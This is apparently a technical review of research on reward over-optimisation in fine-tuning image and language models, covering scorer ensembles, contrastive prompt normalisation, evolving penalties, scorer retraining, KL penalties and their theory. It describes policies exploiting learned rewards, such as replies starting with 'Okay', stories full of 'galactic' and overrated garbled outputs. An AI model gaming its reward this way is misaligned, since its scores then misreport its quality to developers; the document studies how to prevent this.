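Suppose every scorer overrates some type of image by 2 points and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five scorers reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.45 but doesn't reduce the shared 2-point error. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5, the shared error still makes such an image about 55 times as likely as it should be, relative to an image the scorers rate correctly.

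Neither paper separates hard prompts from easy ones. The two sets of experiments may differ partly because of the labels. Smaller reward models can imitate a gold model's preferences more easily than people's, and the models may share some faults.

### Blind spots on hard prompts

We should most expect scorers to share an error on hard inputs. If the training data contain few comparisons about counting, for example, every scorer trained on them may fall back on the same shortcut, such as preferring a sharper picture. If every scorer rates an incorrect image above a correct one, the incorrect image also has the higher mean score and the higher minimum score. A variance penalty can reverse this order only if the scorers disagree more about the incorrect image.

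*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of such a blind spot. The team used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 images for each of 550 prompts, and three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. For each prompt, the team calculated the chance that a scorer would rank a correct image above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table averages these results over 25 kinds of object. TextNorm is the team's own method.

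| Objects requested | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Four | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Six | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

ImageReward and PickScore start from different pretrained models and were trained on different sets of human preferences, yet both become much less accurate as the number of objects requested rises. For "six dogs", they score 0.33 and 0.34, meaning each would rank an incorrect image above a correct one about two thirds of the time. Simply averaging them is therefore unlikely to help much.

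The team's main comparison leaves out prompts on which every image got the same label, since there are then no correct and incorrect images to tell apart. This removes some of the hardest cases. Ten of the benchmark's prompts ask for written text, and only 2 of their 500 images were correct, so at least eight of these prompts had no correct image.

### Checking an image against other prompts

TextNorm estimates a scorer's confidence by asking how well the same image fits other, similar prompts. For "six dogs", these might be "five dogs" and "six cats". A language model writes the contrasting prompts for complicated requests, and simple rules are enough for counting. If r(x, c) is the score of image x for prompt c, then

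TextNorm score = e^(r(x, c)/τ) / (e^(r(x, c)/τ) + the sum of e^(r(x, c′)/τ) over the contrasting prompts c′)

The temperature τ sets how much small differences between raw scores affect the TextNorm score. An image of five dogs might score 2.0 for "six dogs", 2.1 for "five dogs" and 1.8 for "four dogs". With τ = 0.1, its TextNorm score for "six dogs" is 0.26. A plainer image that does show six dogs might score 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5 for the same three prompts, which gives 0.87. TextNorm therefore ranks the six-dog image higher for "six dogs", even though its raw score is lower.

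The method works here because it cancels out anything that raises an image's score equally for every prompt, such as beauty. An image gets credit only for fitting its prompt better than it fits other prompts.

Kim and colleagues apply TextNorm to ImageReward and PickScore and combine the results, using the mean for some prompts and the variance penalty for others. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone had a ranking accuracy of 0.764. Contrasting prompts raised it to 0.780, and adding the second scorer with a variance penalty raised it to 0.822. Using randomly chosen prompts instead of contrasting ones lowered accuracy to 0.641, so the method depends on good contrasts.

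Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 prompts, and people compared 60 sets of images from the resulting models. With supervised training on high-scoring images, the TextNorm model won about twice as many comparisons for faithfulness to the prompt as it lost, and image quality was about the same. With reinforcement learning, the gain in faithfulness was larger but image quality was worse. They suspect quality fell because they tuned TextNorm on labels mainly about faithfulness. TextNorm's formula may also contribute, since it removes the reward for images that look good in general.

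The human evaluation combines all the prompts, so it doesn't show whether the six-object ones improved. The figures by number of objects separate easier prompts from harder ones, but they measure how well the scorers judge the base model's images, and a fine-tuned model might make new kinds of mistakes. TextNorm was worse on some individual prompts. For "two dogs" it scored 0.49, compared with 0.98 for ImageReward and 0.63 for PickScore, though a result from 50 images is noisy.

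TextNorm would be straightforward to use in direct reward fine-tuning, because its score is differentiable whenever the underlying scorer is, but it could be weak on the hardest prompts. With a single contrasting prompt, the slope of the TextNorm score s is proportional to s(1 − s). An image with a score of 0.01 gets a slope about 25 times smaller than one with a score of 0.5, other things being equal. If every image for a prompt clearly fits a different prompt better, training gets little signal to correct the mismatch.

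### Cheaper ensembles and conservative training

Five separate reward models take five times the memory of one. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, avoid most of the extra memory by having three scorers share one 1.3-billion-parameter network. The network converts the answer into a list of features, and three small linear layers, called heads, each compute a score from those features. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

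One trial compared a shared-body ensemble with a single scorer and with an ensemble of three separate scorers, using reinforcement learning and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The single scorer led to over-optimisation. The shared-body ensemble reached a gold score similar to the separate scorers' and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. The results are averages over general instructions, many of them with short factual answers.

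Reward heads that share a body seem a poor defence against blind spots on hard inputs. If the body produces the same features for five cups as for six, no head can distinguish them, and all three will agree. Ahmed and colleagues mention earlier work on summaries in which disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to error. They suggest that their own results may differ because the tasks do.

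Another option is to make a single scorer cautious by changing how it learns. Researchers applied this approach, called conservative training, to promoter design in 2024. A promoter is a stretch of DNA that helps switch a gene on, and the scorer predicts how strongly a given sequence will do so. During training, the developer follows the scorer's own slope uphill from known sequences to find altered ones with high predicted scores, then trains the scorer to rate those lower:

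loss = prediction error + α × (average score of the altered sequences − average score of the known ones)

This method looks for errors by following the scorer's gradient uphill, which is also how direct reward fine-tuning would later lead the generator to exploit them. But nobody measures the altered sequences during training. Some may be better than anything in the data, and the extra term lowers their scores too. A larger α gives more protection against exploitation but makes real discoveries harder to recognise.

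### Adding penalties during training

The methods so far fix the reward before the generator starts training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, change it along the way. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. It can then write one new penalty, such as one for stacking several questions in a single reply. A smaller model checks every later answer against the current list:

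reward = learned reward − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty leaves the list once the habit disappears.

They used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to a patient as a counsellor and to write short stories. They used a separate benchmark for each task as a proxy for true quality.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
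| Counselling, learned reward only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, learned reward only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the learned reward kept rising while benchmark quality fell. About 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. With penalties, quality peaked higher and fell less afterwards.

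The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, so its scores might have favoured answers that avoided the habits it had penalised. Two other judges also preferred the model trained with penalties, which makes this explanation less likely. About half of the counselling gain came from natural and unrepetitive language, one of the benchmark's five categories. Clinical accuracy improved much less, from 3.54 to 3.73 on average late in training.

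The benchmark results are averages, and the method is better suited to widespread habits than to rare failures. The 32 answers come from 16 prompts, and a habit counts only if it appears for at least two of the prompts. If a type of prompt makes up 1% of the training data, the chance that two or more of the 16 prompts are of that type is about 1.1% in a single check, and about 36% at least once in the 40 or so checks of a 200-step run. A failure that occurs on every prompt of that type, and on no others, would therefore often go unnoticed.

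### Retraining the scorer on its mistakes

A developer who knows how a reward model fails can also retrain it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for good answers that a language reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high. To find the good answers, REFORM generates text with a well-behaved language model and, at each step, picks whichever of the model's most likely next words lowers the reward most. To find the bad answers, it uses a badly behaved model and picks whichever likely word raises the reward most. Answers that the reward model ranks on the wrong side of the original comparison become new training examples.

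The retrained scorers were more robust on average when the team padded answers with extra text, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust when it put harmful words in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be due to chance.

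Pathmanathan and Huang report these results for whole test sets. Their search also starts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the scorer already ranks correctly with the most confidence. They chose these pairs because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence training. But the search will tend to find failures on variations of these easy comparisons, not on the rare ones that the scorer never learned to rank.

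Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the scorer, with discouraging results. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from the habits that their penalties had uncovered and added these to the original 30,000 or so. The new scorer was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% versus 78.5%). When they trained the counselling model against it, quality again rose and then fell, and the habits that emerged were mostly different from the first set.

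The two studies are compatible. Pathmanathan and Huang mainly show that a retrained scorer resists particular alterations, and they acknowledge that their search can't find every failure. Baldo and colleagues show what happens when a strong optimiser spends 200 steps searching for the remaining failures.

### When caution penalises the right answer

Disagreement between scorers can mean that one of them has overrated an output, or that the output is correct but unfamiliar. The second case may be common on hard prompts, because the base model rarely answers them correctly, so the scorers have probably seen few correct outputs.

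Suppose three scorers rate two images for "four blue cups to the left of a kettle", and λ is 1.

| Image | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cups (wrong) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| Four cups (right) | 0.6, 1.5, 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

The mean chooses the right image, and both cautious rules choose the wrong one. With λ below 0.75, the variance-penalised rule would also choose correctly. In this section's first example, the cautious rules protected the developer from one scorer's mistake. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which situation they are in.

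*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* acknowledges that the worst-case rule can limit performance because it is so conservative, and Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the alternatives overall. Neither paper tested whether the performance loss occurs mainly on hard inputs. REFORM is unusual in searching for good answers with unfairly low scores, and a developer could do the same for hard prompts.

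A formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues lets researchers check a cautious reward before any training. They sample many outputs for one prompt from the base model, have people judge each one, and weight each judgement in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is the output's combined score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The weighted average estimates the true quality that ideal training would reach on that prompt. If 10 of 100 images are correct and each scores 1 point higher than the incorrect ones, then with β = 0.5 the success rate should rise from 10% to about 45%. If caution makes the correct images score 1 point lower instead, the rate should fall to about 1.5%.

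The estimate applies to each prompt separately, so a developer can use it to compare the mean with the more cautious rules on the hard prompts alone. In the team's language-model experiments, estimates of the gain in learned reward usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt. Judging that many images by hand is expensive, and the method can't predict improvement on a prompt with no correct samples.

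## Trials of regularisation toward the base model

Regularisation limits how far the predictor can move from the base model to raise its score, with the aim of keeping it where the scorer is reliable. Unlike cautious rewards, regularisation does not change the score that the predictor trains on.

### The best model under a KL penalty

The first section stated the solution to the KL-penalised objective, and it takes only a few lines to prove. Fix one prompt. Let q(y) be the base model's probability of output y, p(y) the fine-tuned model's, and r(y) the learned reward. Training maximises

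average of [r(y) − β × log(p(y) / q(y))], over outputs y from the fine-tuned model

Since r(y) equals β × log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β × average of log[p(y) / (q(y) × e^(r(y)/β))]

The products q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so divide each by their total, Z, to get a proper distribution:

p*(y) = q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*. Only the second term depends on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is p = p*.

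*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for a single denoising step of a diffusion model, replacing r with the expected final reward minus the KL costs of the remaining steps.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, and the scorer badly overrates one of them.

| Output | True quality | Learned reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
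|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.5 | 0 | 79.0% | 51.5% | 12.5% |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 20.0% | 35.4% | 23.4% |
| Garbled but overrated | 0 | 3 | 1.0% | 13.1% | 64.0% |

With β = 1, average true quality rises slightly, from 0.595 to 0.612, because the increase in good outputs just outweighs the increase in garbled ones. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.297. Halving β squares the factor e^(r/β), so the garbled output's factor rises from 20 to 403, while the good output's rises from 2.7 to 7.4. The average learned reward rises from 0.23 in the base model to 0.75 with β = 1 and 2.15 with β = 0.5.

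### Hard cases under the penalty

The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, so it preserves the base model's failures along with its strengths. Suppose correct outputs score 1 point higher than incorrect ones and β is 1. If the base model gets a prompt right half the time, the success rate rises to 73%. If it gets a prompt right once in 1,000 tries, the rate rises to only 0.27%, and reaching 50% would require a score gap of 6.9 points.

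Larger improvements in success rate also require far more KL divergence. Raising a prompt's success rate from 80% to 90% requires at least 0.04, while raising it from 0.1% to 90% requires at least 5.9, about 160 times as much. Per unit of KL divergence, the prompt that starts at 80% still gains about 18 times as much success.

A limit on the average KL divergence doesn't prevent large changes on a few prompts. If the average over 1,000 prompts is 0.1, ten of them could have a divergence of 10 each and the rest zero. At a divergence of 10, the fine-tuned model could always produce an output that the base model produces about once in 22,000 tries. Gao and colleagues similarly note that a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

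When the penalty is strong, a prompt's KL divergence under the ideal solution is roughly the variance of the learned reward among the base model's outputs, divided by 2β². A prompt whose scores have twice the standard deviation of another's will therefore have about four times the KL divergence, whether the spread reflects real differences in quality or the scorer's mistakes. The rule for matching the KL budget to the amount of preference data would suggest a smaller divergence on rare prompts, but a single β does not adjust for rarity.

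### A penalty or an early stop?

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty when fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning in their gold-model simulation. At the same KL divergence from the base model, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but the same gold scores. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have.

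The team therefore left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning runs, though they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO, already limits how far the model moves from its own recent versions. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

The image-model comparison in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* suggests the same conclusion. A penalty may be more useful alongside a better reward, as in the gold-model trial that combined a small penalty with an ensemble of scorers.

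### Scaling back the weights

After training with LoRA, a developer can also scale the adapter down from 1 (the fully tuned model) towards 0 (the base model).

Clark and colleagues compared scaling down the adapter with early stopping and a KL penalty in direct reward fine-tuning. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT-LV to maximise HPSv2, then scored the images with PickScore, which the training had not used. A model that has over-optimised HPSv2 should gain less on PickScore or even score lower. Scaling down the adapter worked better than the other two methods. They used a scale of 0.75 for the samples from their large model trained on several rewards.

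The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the KL penalty was the squared difference between the base and fine-tuned models' noise predictions at the last denoising step only. The adapter also changes the image at earlier steps, so a penalty covering every step might have done better. Second, PickScore is a lenient check, because it and the reward model began as the same pretrained model and both learned from human preferences between images. If both overrate extra detail, PickScore will not reveal the problem.

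With scaling, a developer can try any number of scales after a single training run, whereas each new KL weight needs its own run. But the same scale applies to every prompt. A scale of 0.75 might restore the plain style of a simple drawing and also make the model fail again on a prompt that it gets right only at full strength. Clark and colleagues report average scores for the comparison, so we don't know how often either happens.

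### Penalties at every denoising step

Two methods from 2025 apply a KL penalty throughout the denoising process. In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) first train a value function, a network that predicts the average reward of the finished images that a partly denoised image could become. They generate images with the base model, score them, and fit the network's predictions at each denoising step to the final scores.

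The predictor then learns to raise the predicted value at every step. At the same time, a penalty discourages it from moving away from the base model:

penalty = η × (tuned model's next latent − base model's next latent)²

At each denoising step, both models start from the same latent and add normally distributed noise of the same size. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal spread is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so penalising that squared distance has the same effect as penalising the KL divergence of the step.

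The value function is differentiable even when the reward isn't. This let the team fine-tune a protein generator with a reward that favours beta-sheets, flat structures that the base model rarely produced. The tuned model produced clearly more of them, so a KL penalty doesn't always preserve the base model's weaknesses. The reward was a formula based on the proportions of each structure, which are much harder to misjudge than the quality of a picture.

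For images, Dai and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and tested on new prompts.

| Model | Average HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |
| VARD without the KL penalty | 0.3575 |
| VARD | 0.3589 |

The penalty raised the HPSv2 score by only 0.0014. HPSv2 was also the training reward, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better pictures. The team took the DRaFT figures from earlier papers, so other differences between the experiments may also affect the comparison.

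In a more informative test, models were trained on other rewards and evaluated with HPSv2. Without a penalty, the HPSv2 score often ended up much lower. The fall was steepest with the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt. One model tuned without a penalty produced texture-like noise when asked for a painting of a pig. VARD kept the highest HPSv2 scores at moderate levels of the training reward.

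Dai and colleagues also measured how far the images had moved from the base model's. For each prompt, they calculated the FID between the two models' images, then averaged the results. VARD's images stayed closest to the base model's as the reward rose. This is a good sign on prompts that the base model handles well, but on a prompt that it always gets wrong, a low FID might only mean that the tuned model gets it wrong in the same way. The paper reports only the average, so it doesn't show which prompts' images moved most.

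#### SQDF

Kang and colleagues' method, SQDF, fine-tunes the model without training a value function. It denoises a noisy latent by one step with the tuned model, then uses a consistency model to predict the finished image. A consistency model learns to map a noisy latent directly to a clean image, so its prediction is sharper than the blurred average that a standard one-step prediction produces. The reward's gradient passes back through this prediction to the single denoising step, where a KL penalty also applies.

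SQDF also gives less weight to the noisiest steps, where even a good guess is unreliable. With its setting of 0.9 per step, the first of 50 denoising steps counts about 0.6% as much as the last. It draws some of its latents from a buffer of earlier images, which helps preserve variety.

One experiment closely resembles the problem of an imperfect learned reward. The aesthetic predictor served as the true reward, and each method could query it only a limited number of times. All the methods except one reinforcement learning baseline trained against a proxy fitted to the scores it returned. SEIKO, an earlier method, back-propagates the proxy's gradient through the sampling process and includes a KL penalty. For SEIKO and SQDF, the table shows the version of each that reached its highest average score. ImageReward measures faithfulness to the prompt, among other things. Higher numbers are better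 in every column.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with KL | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

All three methods used a KL penalty, but only SQDF kept a good ImageReward score, so a penalty alone is not enough. The table can't show whether SEIKO would have done as well with a stronger one.

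In a separate experiment, the team varied the penalty strength for SQDF, DRaFT and a reinforcement learning method. SQDF usually had the best combination of reward, faithfulness and diversity. But it differs from the other two in several ways, and the penalty may not be the most important difference. Even with the penalty kept, faithfulness and diversity dropped significantly when the team weighted all the denoising steps equally. Removing the image buffer had a smaller effect, raising the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowering diversity from 0.58 to 0.56.

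#### Why the studies seem to disagree

Gao and colleagues found that a penalty gave no benefit beyond that of early stopping, whereas Kang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues, in newer papers, report better trade-offs. The results may differ partly because Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same KL divergence, while the other two groups mostly compared them at the same learned reward.

If Gao and colleagues are right that true quality depends only on the KL divergence, and a penalised run reaches a given learned reward at a lower divergence than an unpenalised one, then the penalised run will have higher true quality at that reward once both runs have passed their peak. It will look better on a plot of true quality against learned reward even though its best checkpoint is no better than the other run's. To show whether the penalty helps, a study would have to compare the best checkpoint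 from each run, preferably with human raters, and neither of the newer papers does this.

### Rare but enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results in principle depends on how rare large errors are.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that if the base model's learned rewards are heavy-tailed, there are models that combine an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

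The proof constructs such a model. Choose a high threshold t and make outputs that score above it more common, until they make up a share c/t of the total. These outputs all score more than t, so they add about c or more to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

where P(U > t) is the base model's chance of producing such an output. The table uses c = 10, so each row describes a model whose average reward is at least 10 points higher than the base model's.

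| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL cost if P(U > t) = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if P(U > t) = e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for departing from the base model shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the new model is almost identical to the base model and no more useful, despite its much higher learned reward. With the light tail, the same increase in learned reward always brings a penalty of about 10.

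If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. In the formula for the best model, the factor e^((V + X)/β) splits into e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), and because of independence the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The true reward therefore rises just as it would with a perfect scorer.

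Independence is a strong assumption. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the scorer makes no errors on outputs whose true reward is below −1 or above 1. On the mediocre outputs in between, its errors are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 4. The highest scores then nearly always belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises the average true reward much above 1.

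To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models for text, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked light-tailed, although one test of the larger model on random text was ambiguous. The team also searched for the text that the larger model would score highest. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extraordinarily unlikely under the base language model. A fine-tuned model that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the base model, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

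The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely for these scorers, though more powerful searches might change that conclusion. The theorem doesn't apply to PickScore and HPSv2, because they measure the similarity between a prompt and an image on a scale with a maximum. Yet models trained on such scorers do over-optimise. The paper's explanation for language models is that error and true quality are not independent, since outputs that exploit the scorer also tend to be bad. In that case, a KL penalty comes with no guarantee, even when the tails are light.

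The theorem also shows only that a harmful model exists, not that training will produce it. According to the paper, ordinary training with a fixed penalty will probably raise both the reward and the KL divergence, and could still improve true quality.

### Adding the original training loss

A developer can also keep training on real examples while optimising the reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, studied this for language models trained directly on comparisons by DPO. Their method minimises

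preference loss + weight × imitation loss

The imitation loss is the ordinary loss for copying good answers, such as the preferred answers in the comparisons.

Training on comparisons alone can let a DPO model favour an answer that nobody has rated. The imitation loss prevents this by rewarding a high probability for the preferred answer. In the team's smallest example, with three possible answers and a single comparison, a model trained only on the preference loss could produce the worthless third answer half the time, while a model that minimises the combined loss always produces the preferred answer.

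DPO already contains a KL weight, but Liu and colleagues point out that it changes only the size of each example's gradient, while the imitation loss also changes the direction. They prove that their objective is equivalent to a cautious one that trains the model against the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. The trained model's shortfall relative to any other model shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. This holds only if the comparisons cover the kinds of answers that the other model gives, so the guarantee is of no use for a rare type of prompt with no good answers in the data.

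In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, the combined loss reduced over-optimisation and did better than DPO on standard benchmarks.

For an image model, the equivalent is the denoising loss on real pictures, which ImageReFL includes. Unlike a KL penalty, this loss can pull the model towards something better than the base model. For example, a real photograph of four cups beside a kettle shows four cups, even if the base model always draws five. But the base model was originally trained on this loss and still fails, so repeating the same data will probably not help much. Real examples chosen to match the hard prompts might help, but we can't tell from ImageReFL's trial because it changed several things at once and reported averages.

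### Does caution in one stage cause trouble in the next?

Developers often train a language model in two stages, first on a fixed set of comparisons and then by reinforcement learning against a learned reward. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stronger KL constraint in the first stage makes the second less safe, contrary to what one might expect.

In one trial, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model by DPO with three values of β, then trained each version on school maths problems to maximise the reward from an ensemble of three smaller reward models. The true reward was the share of correct final answers. To measure damage, they divided each reward by its starting value, subtracted the true reward from the learned one, and summed the positive differences over the run.

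| β in the first stage | Damage |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

The evidence for a paradox is weak. There are only three runs, with no repeats, and three unrelated numbers would come out in this order one time in six. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means that the learned reward had fallen relative to the true one, but the measure does not account for this. In the run with the lowest β, the gap went as low as −3 million, presumably because the starting value in the denominator was close to zero.

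The design also made the strength of the second-stage KL penalty proportional to the β used in the first stage, so the results can't isolate the effect of changing β in the first stage.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the model's answers less varied and so easier to exploit. But the three models were almost equally varied before the second stage, with an entropy of 0.81 to 0.82, and the most constrained one became slightly more varied during that stage. In the appendix, they also derive that variety increases with β, which contradicts the proposition they are trying to prove. They recommend keeping β below about 1.08, a figure they got by fitting a three-parameter curve to three points. Their general warning is still reasonable, since staying close to one model doesn't ensure that later training against a different reward will be safe.

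### Comparing the options

| Method | What it limits | What it takes to try another strength | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Average change in outputs | A new training run | Base model's predictions during training |
| VARD | Change at each denoising step | A new training run | A value function, with its own training and memory |
| SQDF | Change at each denoising step | A new training run | A consistency model and an image buffer |
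| LoRA scaling | Size of the change in weights | Rescaling the adapter | None |
| Early stopping | Length of training | Testing another saved checkpoint | Storage for checkpoints |
| Original training loss | Loss of fit to real examples | A new training run | Suitable examples |

None of the trials in this section has separate results for easy and hard cases. The closest evidence is the maths experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where the model came to solve more problems within 256 attempts. However, the training problems changed along with the penalty, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

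For direct reward fine-tuning, LoRA scaling would let a developer run the missing experiment with little compute. The developer could take one trained adapter, generate images at five scales from the same new starting noise, and have people judge them, with separate results for prompts the base model usually gets right and prompts it usually gets wrong. The experiment needs both groups because testing only on the base model's failures puts the settings closest to the base model at a disadvantage.
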